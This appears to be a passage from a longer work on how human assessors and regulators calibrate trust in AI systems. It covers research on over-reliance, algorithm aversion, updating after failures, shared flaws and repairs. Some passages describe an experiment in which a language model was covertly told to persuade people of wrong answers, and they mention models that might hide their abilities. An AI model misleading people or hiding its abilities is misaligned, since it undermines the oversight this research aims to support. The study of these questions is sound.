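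An assessor may feel confident in her own answers, but that doesn't guarantee that her agreement with a system is good evidence of its accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately difficult, so a specialist would probably do better in her own field. But if her errors resemble the system's, which is plausible when a model has learned from experts like her, she will often agree with it because they make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on a model that shares their biases and too little on one that could correct them.

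### Four experiments with right and wrong assistants

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how reliable an AI assistant is from repeated conversations with it. They registered the hypotheses and design of each experiment in advance. Participants were taking advice, and three of the four groups were undergraduates at one American university.

Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and stating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's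 original answer. The main measure was how often participants then switched to the model's answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, they adopted the assistant's answer 95 percent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80 percent if it had been right in two, and 61 percent if it had been right in none. The students had therefore learned something about the assistant's reliability, but most still let it change their mind after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong.

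The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The three figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent, so the assistant's record made no measurable difference.

The third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95 percent, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. How often it succeeded depended on its record and on whether people had received feedback:

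| | Assistant right in the first four conversations | Assistant wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. In the top row, feedback protected people from wrong advice when the assistant had a bad record, but not when it had a good one. When an assistant that had been right four times was then wrong, two thirds of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Four successes are very weak evidence of reliability, since by the exact version of the formula above they are compatible with an error rate of up to 53 percent.

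Some students in this experiment saw a one-line hint, such as a statement that the correct answer was A, instead of having a conversation. Hints changed students' minds 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for conversations. With feedback, a good record also raised the rate for hints, from 6 to 25 percent. Students may therefore have learned whether the assistant's answers tended to be right, without developing anything like a personal relationship with it.

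The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using adults recruited online who received feedback. Across all conversations, people accepted the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent of the time. In the fifth conversation, they accepted the AI's answer 90 percent of the time if its earlier answers had all been right, and 55 percent if only half had been. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and their weak explanations may have offset the benefit of a good record.

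Participants sometimes noticed the assistant's errors without trusting it less. In the third experiment, those who got no feedback sided with the assistant in 81 percent of their earlier disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. They had rejected about half of its false arguments, but were no more sceptical of it when they reached the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An assessor could make the same mistake by rejecting one bad claim in a developer's report and then reading the next page as trustingly as before. Counting the claims she checks and how many are wrong would help her avoid this.

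People were also poor at judging why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely, although the cause was always an instruction. For someone assessing a model that might hide its abilities or intentions, these two explanations lead to very different verdicts.

Expertise may offer little protection against persuasion. People who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. However, students' self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of the expertise gained over a career. The participants also earned nothing for being right, and the assistant argued for assigned answers as persuasively as it could, unlike an ordinary AI tool. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply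 to assessors. The effect of feedback is better established, because it appeared both in a comparison of the first two experiments and under random assignment in the third.

### Assessors rarely find out whether they were right

Assessors work in conditions much like the study's condition without feedback. They never see how the systems they rejected would have performed. A rare fault in a system they accepted may take years to appear, and even then investigators may blame the operator. The participants who did learn got a clear answer from an authoritative source within minutes. Twenty years of assessments may therefore teach an assessor a great deal about how developers write, but little about which systems turn out to be safe.

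Research on people working with AI has also mostly left out feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers in any condition, and none tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others.

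People working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in studies without feedback, and slightly better in studies with it. The difference was clearest when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, though the gain could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people need to see the correct answers to learn when an explanation is good.

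An agency could supply some of the missing feedback. It could give assessors the files of old cases whose outcomes are now known, ask for the probability that each system was unsafe, and then immediately tell them the outcome. The cases would have to include systems that this agency rejected but other countries accepted, since approved systems alone would reveal only mistaken approvals. Assessors would also need many cases, because a few outcomes are weak evidence of an assessor's accuracy.

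### From one success to another task

An assessor who knows that a system did well on a task still has to judge how it would do on tasks that nobody tested. People routinely make such judgements about each other. For example, a student who solves a difficult equation can almost certainly add fractions, because mathematical abilities tend to go together and almost everyone finds adding fractions easier.

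A success on a hard problem is better evidence of ability than a success on an easy one, provided the problems have the same order of difficulty for everyone who attempts them. Suppose a strong student solves a hard problem 60 percent of the time and a weak student solves it 10 percent of the time. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the student is strong by six. If they solve an easy problem 98 and 80 percent of the time, a correct answer multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

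The order of difficulty can be different for an AI system than for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests to ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the adults 67 percent, but the share of people who failed a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it. ChatGPT got roughly one in five wrong both among the problems people found easiest and among those they found hardest.

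Another 911 people predicted how likely the AI was to solve particular problems, and could earn money for accurate predictions. On average they expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy ones and too pessimistic for the hard ones. When participants saw the AI solve a problem, they raised their expectations more if people found that problem hard. The increase was about 13 percentage points larger for the hardest problems than for the easiest, although for this AI a success on a hard problem was no stronger evidence of its ability than a success on an easy one. When the AI failed, participants lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy.

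Experience did not reliably correct the error. In a further experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or to the AI. They saw whether the one they chose succeeded, but not how the other would have done. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. At the end, 34 percent of those who had worked with a human-like AI, which had a name and typed out its answers, chose it for the easy problems as well as the hard ones, compared with 15 percent of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box".

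Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked at a much wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 judgements from members of the public. For each judgement, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. They generalised mainly between subjects that seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism.

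Apparent similarity between questions could mislead people. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track soccer players who swapped positions, they became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality rests on, but failed to identify which of two simple stories described something clearly morally wrong.

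A more capable system can cause more errors if its strengths encourage people to use it where it is weak. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. If users recognise the first model's limits and give it only 100 arithmetic questions, it makes no errors. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and give it 100 questions of each kind, it gets the 100 basic calculus questions wrong.

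To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program on the survey to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models. GPT-4's performance matched expectations best when users needed only 50 percent confidence to rely on a model, but came last, behind much smaller models, when they needed 99 percent. The scores at the 99 percent threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations were simulated, so this is weak evidence that better models are more dangerous in high-stakes use.

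The specific failures in both studies are out of date because developers have since released far more capable models. An assessor cannot assume that a current model will either fail or succeed at fractions. The evidence about people's expectations should stay relevant for longer. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. An assessor who reads a system's excellent legal argument may therefore wrongly assume that the system checked its citations.

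### First impressions

People may trust an AI system before it has given them any reason to. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI adviser won 83 percent of its first disagreements, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. After four correct answers, the AI won 90 percent, which was not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high, without having to build up gradually, and falls when people see evidence of errors.

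The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. The assistant gave the right answer in 80 percent of the first disagreements but only half of the last ones, which made any growth in trust harder to detect. In an unplanned comparison that corrected for this, success rose from 74 to 90 percent. Assessors may also be less likely than students to rely heavily on an assistant at first, since the professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment discounted all advice.

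A developer's claimed accuracy can act as a first impression too. Yin and colleagues found that the claimed figure still influenced people after they had seen the model perform. But the screen repeated the figure with every prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its influence lasted from the early claim and how much came from the reminders.

None of these experiments compared a system that failed early with one that failed equally often but late. If the system stays the same and the trials are independent, two failures in 100 trials are the same evidence whenever they occur. An agency could check whether order affects its assessors' judgement by giving two groups the same test log in opposite orders and asking both for the probability that the system is unsafe. But if the developer changed the system during testing, the later results should count for more.

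### Signs of extrapolating from a demonstration

All these errors are easier to make with demonstrations, because the developer usually chooses both the tasks and the successes that the assessor sees. Suppose a system completes a task only 30 percent of the time. A developer who records 40 attempts has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least ten successes. An assessor who sees only ten successes and applies the 3/*n* rule will get an upper bound of roughly 30 percent on the failure rate, when the true rate is 70 percent.

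Several signs suggest that an assessor is concluding more than she has seen:

- She knows how many successes she watched, but not how many attempts the developer made or who picked the examples.
- Her estimate would be the same after 10 clean trials as after 10,000.
- She describes the system with a general word such as "careful" or "intelligent", and uses it to predict how the system will handle a task that nobody tested.
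- What impressed her would have been hard for a person, and she has assumed that the easier parts of the job need no test.
- She counts an answer as correct because it was the one she would have given.
- She cannot name a result that would have made her less confident.

If she recognises any of these, she can write down what she expects the system to do on a new set of cases, choose the cases without the developer's help, and compare the results with her prediction. If she expected the system to get 95 percent of 200 cases right and it gets 70 percent, the demonstration misled her. The new cases should include some that seem too easy to be worth testing.

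## Reacting to an observed error

An assessor who tests a learned system on enough new cases will eventually see it fail, and must then decide how much less to trust it. The best-known experiments on this question suggest that people give up on a machine more readily than on a person who makes larger mistakes. But none of the participants were assessors, and later experiments have not always found the same thing.

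### The original experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 people. Three took place in a university laboratory, with participants in their early twenties on average, and two recruited people online. Participants decided whose forecasts would determine their own pay. This is closer to choosing a system than to taking advice on a single case, but the choice affected nobody else.

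In the first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They saw details of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built it using data on hundreds of past students.

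Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts of students' percentiles and saw the true percentile after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, while a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

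A later study asked 1,036 people online to forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. It had the same four groups, but with ten practice forecasts and one paid one. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* give the number of people in each group who chose the model:

| What people saw before choosing | Students' success | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
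| Neither set of forecasts | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model perform reduced the share of people who chose it from 64 to 24 percent in the first study and from 57 to 43 percent in the airline study. Seeing their own errors made no measurable difference to their choices.

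The model was the better choice, since people's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when forecasting students' success and 90 to 97 percent larger when ranking states. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it. Pride cannot fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

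Seeing the model err made people's beliefs about its accuracy more realistic, though still too optimistic. In the first study, the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28 percent, and the real figure was about 18 percent.

People's mistake was in how they acted on those beliefs. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated, on average, that the model would come close 37 percent of the time and they themselves 32 percent, yet 77 percent of them bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. An error is evidence that the model is imperfect, but also that the task is hard, which is a reason to expect less of the human too. An assessor who sees a classifier miss several collapsed lungs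 may be right to lower her estimate of its accuracy and still be wrong to think that radiologists would have found them. If her standard is human performance, she needs to know how radiologists did on the same scans.

### Replications and contrary results

The large airline study replicated one that Dietvorst and colleagues had run with 410 people. They repeated it because some similar earlier studies had found weaker results. The effect appeared again, but it was 14 percentage points, much smaller than the 40 points in the first study. The two re-analyses of the original data also reproduced the published results. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

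Open data of this sort is uncommon in research on human-AI interaction. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, writes that fewer than 10 percent of the papers he has read in the field made their data openly available. He advises readers to change their minds only slightly after any single result until independent teams have replicated it in preregistered studies.

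*Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023) looked for the effect in another setting and did not find it. Participants acting as investors tied their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After an error, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager. They were slow to move to the algorithm because they had trouble telling skill from luck. An assessor with a short test record has the same difficulty, whether she is assessing a machine or a team of people.

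Longer experience may even increase the use of an algorithm that often errs. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked people to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with feedback after each round. People could use a computer with a 70 percent success rate, which would be wrong about 12 times in 40, yet they came to use it more often. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, they had learned to judge the limits of their own abilities better. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, too, most students still let an AI assistant change their minds after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row.

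Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that other recent work disputes that people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found in a preregistered online experiment that people did not systematically favour answers to economic questions because a human had written them. That experiment is about authorship labels more than errors, so it does not directly contradict Dietvorst and colleagues.

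The reaction may also depend on how much control people keep. In the follow-up *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Studies that offer an all-or-nothing choice, as the first one did, may therefore overstate how harshly people react to errors when they have other options. An assessor who can restrict an approval to certain hospitals has more options than the first study's participants had.

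### Perfection, learning and convention

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's, among the possible causes of aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people may forgive humans partly because they have to, since a patient whose doctor gets a diagnosis wrong will still need a doctor next time. This cannot fully explain the results of the forecasting experiments, where the participants needed neither forecaster again.

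One explanation, associated with the psychologist Mary Dzindolet, is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so are shocked when one errs. Expectations in the airline study were unrealistic. The control group thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got 6. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, when people managed about 2. Seeing the forecasts roughly halved both expectations, to 15 for the model and 8 for the person. On this measure, people learned about as much from human errors as from the model's, although their general confidence showed a clear drop only for the model.

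Two other results from Dietvorst and colleagues count against shock as the main cause. In the smaller airline study, people who had watched the model said on average that it had performed about as well as they expected. In the larger one, seeing the model perform lowered the share who chose it from 63 to 55 percent even among people who thought it more likely than themselves to be exactly right. That drop is smaller than the one in the full sample, so expectations of perfection may explain part of the effect. The comparison is imperfect, because watching the model also changed who held that opinion.

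People may also forgive humans because they expect them to learn from their mistakes. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* describes research in which aversion depended on whether people thought that algorithms and humans learn from mistakes. Taly Reich, a marketing researcher, is the best-known proponent of this explanation. Participants in four of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. These ratings show that participants believed humans learn better, but not that this belief caused their choices.

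The belief also overstated how much people improve. In the study where all 206 participants got feedback on both sets of forecasts, people's average error was 29.1 percentiles during the 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 in the ten that followed. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that people improve before excusing their errors on that ground. She should also find out whether the AI system can change in use. Many learned systems stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, which she should judge separately.

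The third explanation is that people are harsh on whatever is not the usual way of doing things, whether or not a machine is involved. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suspected this and ran two studies with a total of 1,199 Americans recruited online, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

In the first, 594 people read that a state commission was reviewing how colleges screen applicants. The commission had tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that humans were the conventional method, and others that algorithms were. Both groups read that the conventional method had been in place for ten years, that 85 percent of comparable users relied on it, and that the system depended on it.

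Participants rated how serious the error was and how much it concerned them, on scales from 1 to 6. When humans were the usual method, the algorithm's error was rated 5.01 on average and the identical human error 4.23. When algorithms were the usual method, the averages were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. It shrank mostly because participants judged the human more harshly. They judged the algorithm only slightly more leniently.

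Convention mattered more when participants recommended a method for the future. When humans were the usual method, 55 percent still recommended humans after the human officer had erred, but only 11 percent recommended algorithms after the algorithm had erred. When algorithms were the usual method, the figures were 18 percent for humans and 19 percent for algorithms. In the second study, a company tested either a human analyst or an algorithm on loudspeakers, and whichever was tested missed 12 of 30 faulty ones. When algorithms were the usual method, 31 percent still favoured the algorithm after it had erred, but only 7 percent still favoured the human after the human had erred.

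These participants were closer to an assessor's position than those who bet on forecasts, because they judged a method from a reviewer's test results. But they were members of the public reading about invented cases, and Tariq and colleagues did not preregister their predictions. The harsher treatment of new methods may also have been partly reasonable. Participants never learned how the untested method would have performed, ten years of widespread use suggests that a method works tolerably well, and replacing it takes resources. These reasons apply more to the recommendations than to the ratings of how serious an identical error was. A smaller gap remained in those ratings even when the algorithm was the usual method.

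If assessors behave in the same way, they will judge errors in the first learned system of its kind more harshly than errors in the tenth. They may also be too forgiving of old software. An assessor can check for this by asking whether she would treat the same test result differently if the new system had been in use for ten years and the old one had just arrived. If so, she should have evidence from those ten years that justifies the difference.

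### Which errors cost the most trust

An error on an easy task seems more damning than an error on a hard one. People in the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux lowered their expectations of an AI more when it failed at something easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use a tool.

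Researchers recruited 577 American adults online. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, an unplanned analysis also found lower bids after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

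Bids for a chance to use the tool were only 6 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one, which does not look like a sharp loss of trust. If people had taken the success rates at face value, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. People undervalued the better tool far more than the worse one. However, the gap between the bids and these values is not a clean measure of error, because success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool and some people may dislike gambling.

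Failures on easy tasks may have done little damage to trust because participants could see the pattern. A tool that reliably fails at three-box diagrams is odd but predictable, so people can avoid using it for them. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by making error patterns harder to notice. For an assessor, how hard a task is for humans matters less than whether she can predict where the system will fail. She should also ask how common the failing cases are, since easy cases often make up most of the work.

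Errors also differ in whether the system fails at the task it was trained for or at something it was never trained to do. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people online monitor a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. For one group, all the model's errors were on cats and dogs, while for the other they were on animals such as squirrels, which the model had no category for. The model marked every error as a low-confidence decision.

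The groups did not differ measurably in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it, though the study was designed to detect only medium-sized effects and could have missed a small difference in trust. Participants who saw errors only on unfamiliar animals did find the model's workings easier to understand. An assessor should care more than these participants did about whether an error occurs on a familiar or an unfamiliar kind of input. Missing a collapsed lung on an ordinary adult scan bears directly on whether a classifier meets its standard, while a wrong answer on a scan of a dog raises the question of whether anything stops unsuitable images from reaching it.

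None of these experiments separated the effect of misses from that of false alarms. Both errors that Tariq and colleagues described, for example, were misses. People in different positions will also see different errors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 chest scans show a collapsed lung, and a classifier finds 90 percent of these but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the healthy scans. It will produce one miss and about 50 false alarms per 1,000 scans. The hospital's doctors will notice the false alarms the same day and may never hear of the miss, while a regulator who relies on injury reports will hear mostly about misses. The doctors could come to distrust the classifier for its false alarms while the regulator considers it too lenient, because each is generalising from the errors that reached them. An assessor needs both error rates, and she should weigh them by the harm each kind of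 error does rather than by how vivid it is.

### When a sharp loss of trust is rational

How far one failure should move an assessor depends on how much evidence lay behind her earlier belief. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent this. It describes uncertainty about a rate, such as how often a system fails, using two numbers, *a* and *b*. Roughly speaking, someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief is as sure as if she had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. Her expected failure rate is

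*a* / (*a* + *b*).

To update the belief, she adds each new failure to *a* and each new success to *b*.

Suppose two assessors both expect a system to fail 0.1 percent of the time. One has studied years of records, and her belief is Beta(10, 9990), as if she had seen 10,000 trials. The other is relying on the developer's reputation and a few documents, and his belief is Beta(0.1, 99.9), which is worth only 100 trials. They then watch 100 trials together, and the system fails once. Their new expected failure rates are

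first assessor: (10 + 1) / (10,000 + 100) ≈ 0.11%

second assessor: (0.1 + 1) / (100 + 100) = 0.55%.

Her estimate has hardly changed and his has risen more than fivefold, yet both have reasoned correctly. The failure can also reverse his verdict without affecting hers. Suppose "unsafe" means failing more than once in 100 uses, and both will accept a system if the chance that it is unsafe is no more than 5 percent. His probability that it is unsafe rises from about 2 percent to about 16 percent, so he should now reject it. Hers was negligible before the test and still is.

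A sharp reaction can therefore be the right response for an assessor who knew little beforehand, which is common with a new kind of learned system, so it is not in itself a sign of bias. But someone whose beliefs change easily after a failure should also change them easily after successes. If the 100 trials had produced no failures, the second assessor's expected failure rate should have halved, to 0.05 percent. An assessor who drops a system after one failure but would have dismissed 100 successes as proving nothing is not updating consistently.

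One failure can also matter a great deal if it suggests that something has gone badly wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a developer has shipped a faulty version that fails 5 percent of the time, and otherwise expects a sound version that fails 0.1 percent of the time. If the system fails on the first trial, the probability that it is faulty rises to about 50 percent, because a faulty version was 50 times as likely to fail. If the system then succeeds on the next 99 trials, the probability falls to about 0.7 percent, lower than before testing began, because a faulty version would very rarely succeed on all 99. An assessor who remembers the failure but forgets the successes will overestimate the chance that the system is faulty.

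The kind of failure can matter more than its frequency. If a safety case claims that a medical pump's software can never deliver ten times the prescribed dose, a single overdose of that size refutes the claim, however many correct doses came before it. The assessor then has reason to doubt the analysis that produced the claim, and perhaps other claims based on it.

To find out whether its assessors overreact to failures, an agency can ask them before a test how many trials' worth of evidence their current belief represents. It can then calculate how far a failure should shift that belief and compare this with the actual shift.

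### The argument from shared flaws

There is one serious argument for treating a machine's error as worse than an identical human error. Tariq and colleagues mention a version of it when they list the belief that algorithms would keep making systematic errors among the proposed reasons for distrust. In full, it runs as follows:

1. All copies of a learned system are the same, so they respond to the same input in the same way.
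2. The error that the assessor saw came from a flaw in the system and not from passing circumstances.
3. Every copy will therefore make the same error whenever a similar case arises.
4. A human's error often comes from a lapse or a personal habit, which colleagues need not share.
5. One machine error therefore predicts more future errors than one human error does, and deserves more weight.

The argument is strongest where people rely on a second opinion. If two radiologists each miss 1 percent of collapsed lungs, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only once in 10,000 collapsed lungs. Two copies of a classifier that misses 1 percent will miss the same ones, so the second copy adds no protection. A shared flaw can also cause many failures at once. For example, an unusual road sign could stop a whole fleet of self-driving cars. Someone who discovers the flaw can also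 exploit it in every copy.

The second premise often fails, however. The output of many language models is partly random, so the same request can produce an error once and a correct answer the next time. An error may also depend on a combination of circumstances that rarely recurs. The fourth premise is doubtful as well, since people who learned from the same textbooks share blind spots, and everyone on a night shift gets tired.

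A flaw shared by every copy of an AI system may not raise the average number of failures. A classifier that misses 1 percent of collapsed lungs across all hospitals misses as many patients as a group of radiologists with the same overall miss rate, though its misses are concentrated on one type of scan. If the assessor's tests were representative, her estimated failure rate already includes the shared flaw, and an extra penalty would count it twice. She should add a penalty only for what the rate leaves out, such as failures that happen at the same time or a backup that fails with the original.

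Successes are also more informative when all copies of a system are identical. If one copy of a classifier completes 3,000 representative trials without a miss, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate, about 0.1 percent, applies to every identical copy used in the same way, whereas a radiologist's 3,000 correct readings are much weaker evidence about her colleagues. Anyone who gives a machine's errors extra weight because all copies are alike must also give its successes extra weight. A developer can also correct every copy with one update, although a faulty update spreads just as quickly.

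Shared flaws do not justify the behaviour that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. Their participants were choosing a forecaster for at most ten forecasts and did not have to consider errors repeated across many copies of the model. Most of those who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts had seen the model do better.

Premise 2 is the one for an assessor to investigate, because she can often test it. She can repeat the failed case many times and then vary it, for example by changing the brightness of a scan or rewording a request. If the system fails on 90 of 100 close variants, she has found a flaw that every copy probably shares, and she next needs to establish how often such cases occur in use. If it fails on only one of the 100, the original error is much weaker evidence about any particular type of case, and she can count it as one failure among all her trials.

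## Judging a system after it has been repaired

When a failure comes from a flaw, the developer usually repairs the system and asks the assessor to judge it again. She then has to decide how much the failure and the earlier successes still count, and how far to trust the developer's account of what went wrong.

### How trust falls and returns

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with a pump that sometimes developed a fault. Their trust dropped when a fault appeared and recovered gradually. It depended on their earlier trust as well as on how well the plant was running, so it lagged behind events. In 2021 Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang modelled trust ratings moment by moment, using a Beta distribution in which a failure could count for more than a success.

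Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied people playing many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm. In each round, players chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their move or switched. Afterwards they could see how both choices would have turned out. Players often relied too little on the algorithm, especially if it had made mistakes early on, but relied on it increasingly after early successes. Rejecting the advice made players consistently more likely to reject it again, while the effect of accepting it depended on the result.

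An assessor who has suspended a system gets no such feedback, so her distrust can outlast the flaw unless someone keeps testing.

After an AI system fails, people's stated trust in it may not match how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell modestly and people's use of the advice fell by even less. None of the six studies formally tested whether reliance matched the AI's performance, so the evidence is thin.

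*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite mismatch, in which people who questioned an AI agent about moral problems rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it. An agency that wants to know whether its staff have recovered from a tool's failure should therefore count how often they follow the tool, as well as asking whether they trust it.

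People can lose trust in systems that made no errors because another system did. In another experiment that de Visser and colleagues report, about 160 people supervised four drones that automatically identified targets. They could check the image before accepting an identification. For some participants, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Of these participants, those who received no accuracy information did not trust the faulty drone measurably less than the others. Those who received it trusted the faulty drone much less, but they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than people whose drones were all perfect.

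That was a mistake, because the participants knew how accurate each drone was. An assessor who grew suspicious of a developer's other models after one of them failed would be less clearly mistaken, since the models may share training data and methods. She should ask whether the other models share the cause of the failure.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Fike and colleagues summarise de Visser, Pak and Shaw as arguing that trust may not return after a failure in the way it first grew, and that restoring it may take different information, such as an apology or an explanation. De Visser and colleagues recommend such repairs when people trust a machine too little, and lowering expectations when they trust it too much. Choosing between the two requires knowing how good the system is, which is what the assessor is trying to find out. The developer has an interest in raising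 the assessor's trust whether it is too low or too high.

In a 2023 experiment, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials worked worst, and the other three did about equally well. The experiment shows how people feel about a robot after hearing such statements, but not how much the statements should have reassured them.

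A developer's statement about a repair, like a persuasive safety case, should reassure an assessor only if it would be harder to produce after a failed repair. An apology doesn't meet this test, because a developer can apologise just as easily whether or not the repair worked.

An explanation can be better evidence that a repair worked if it leads to a prediction. Suppose the developer of an X-ray classifier blames the missed lungs on one scanner cropping images too tightly, and predicts which new scans the old version will get wrong and the new version will get right. If such a prediction comes true 90 percent of the time after a successful repair and 15 percent of the time after a failed one, then seeing it come true lowers the chance that the repair failed from 20 percent to 4 percent. An equally fluent explanation that predicts nothing may reassure the assessor just as much, but it is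 little better than the apology as evidence that the repair worked.

Some denials and promises are also more useful than others. A claim that the hospital's network was at fault is useful if the hospital's logs can confirm it. A developer risks nothing by promising to do better, but one who doubted the repair would expect to lose money by promising to withdraw the product automatically if it missed more than a stated share of cases.

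### Why both assessors need 900 trials

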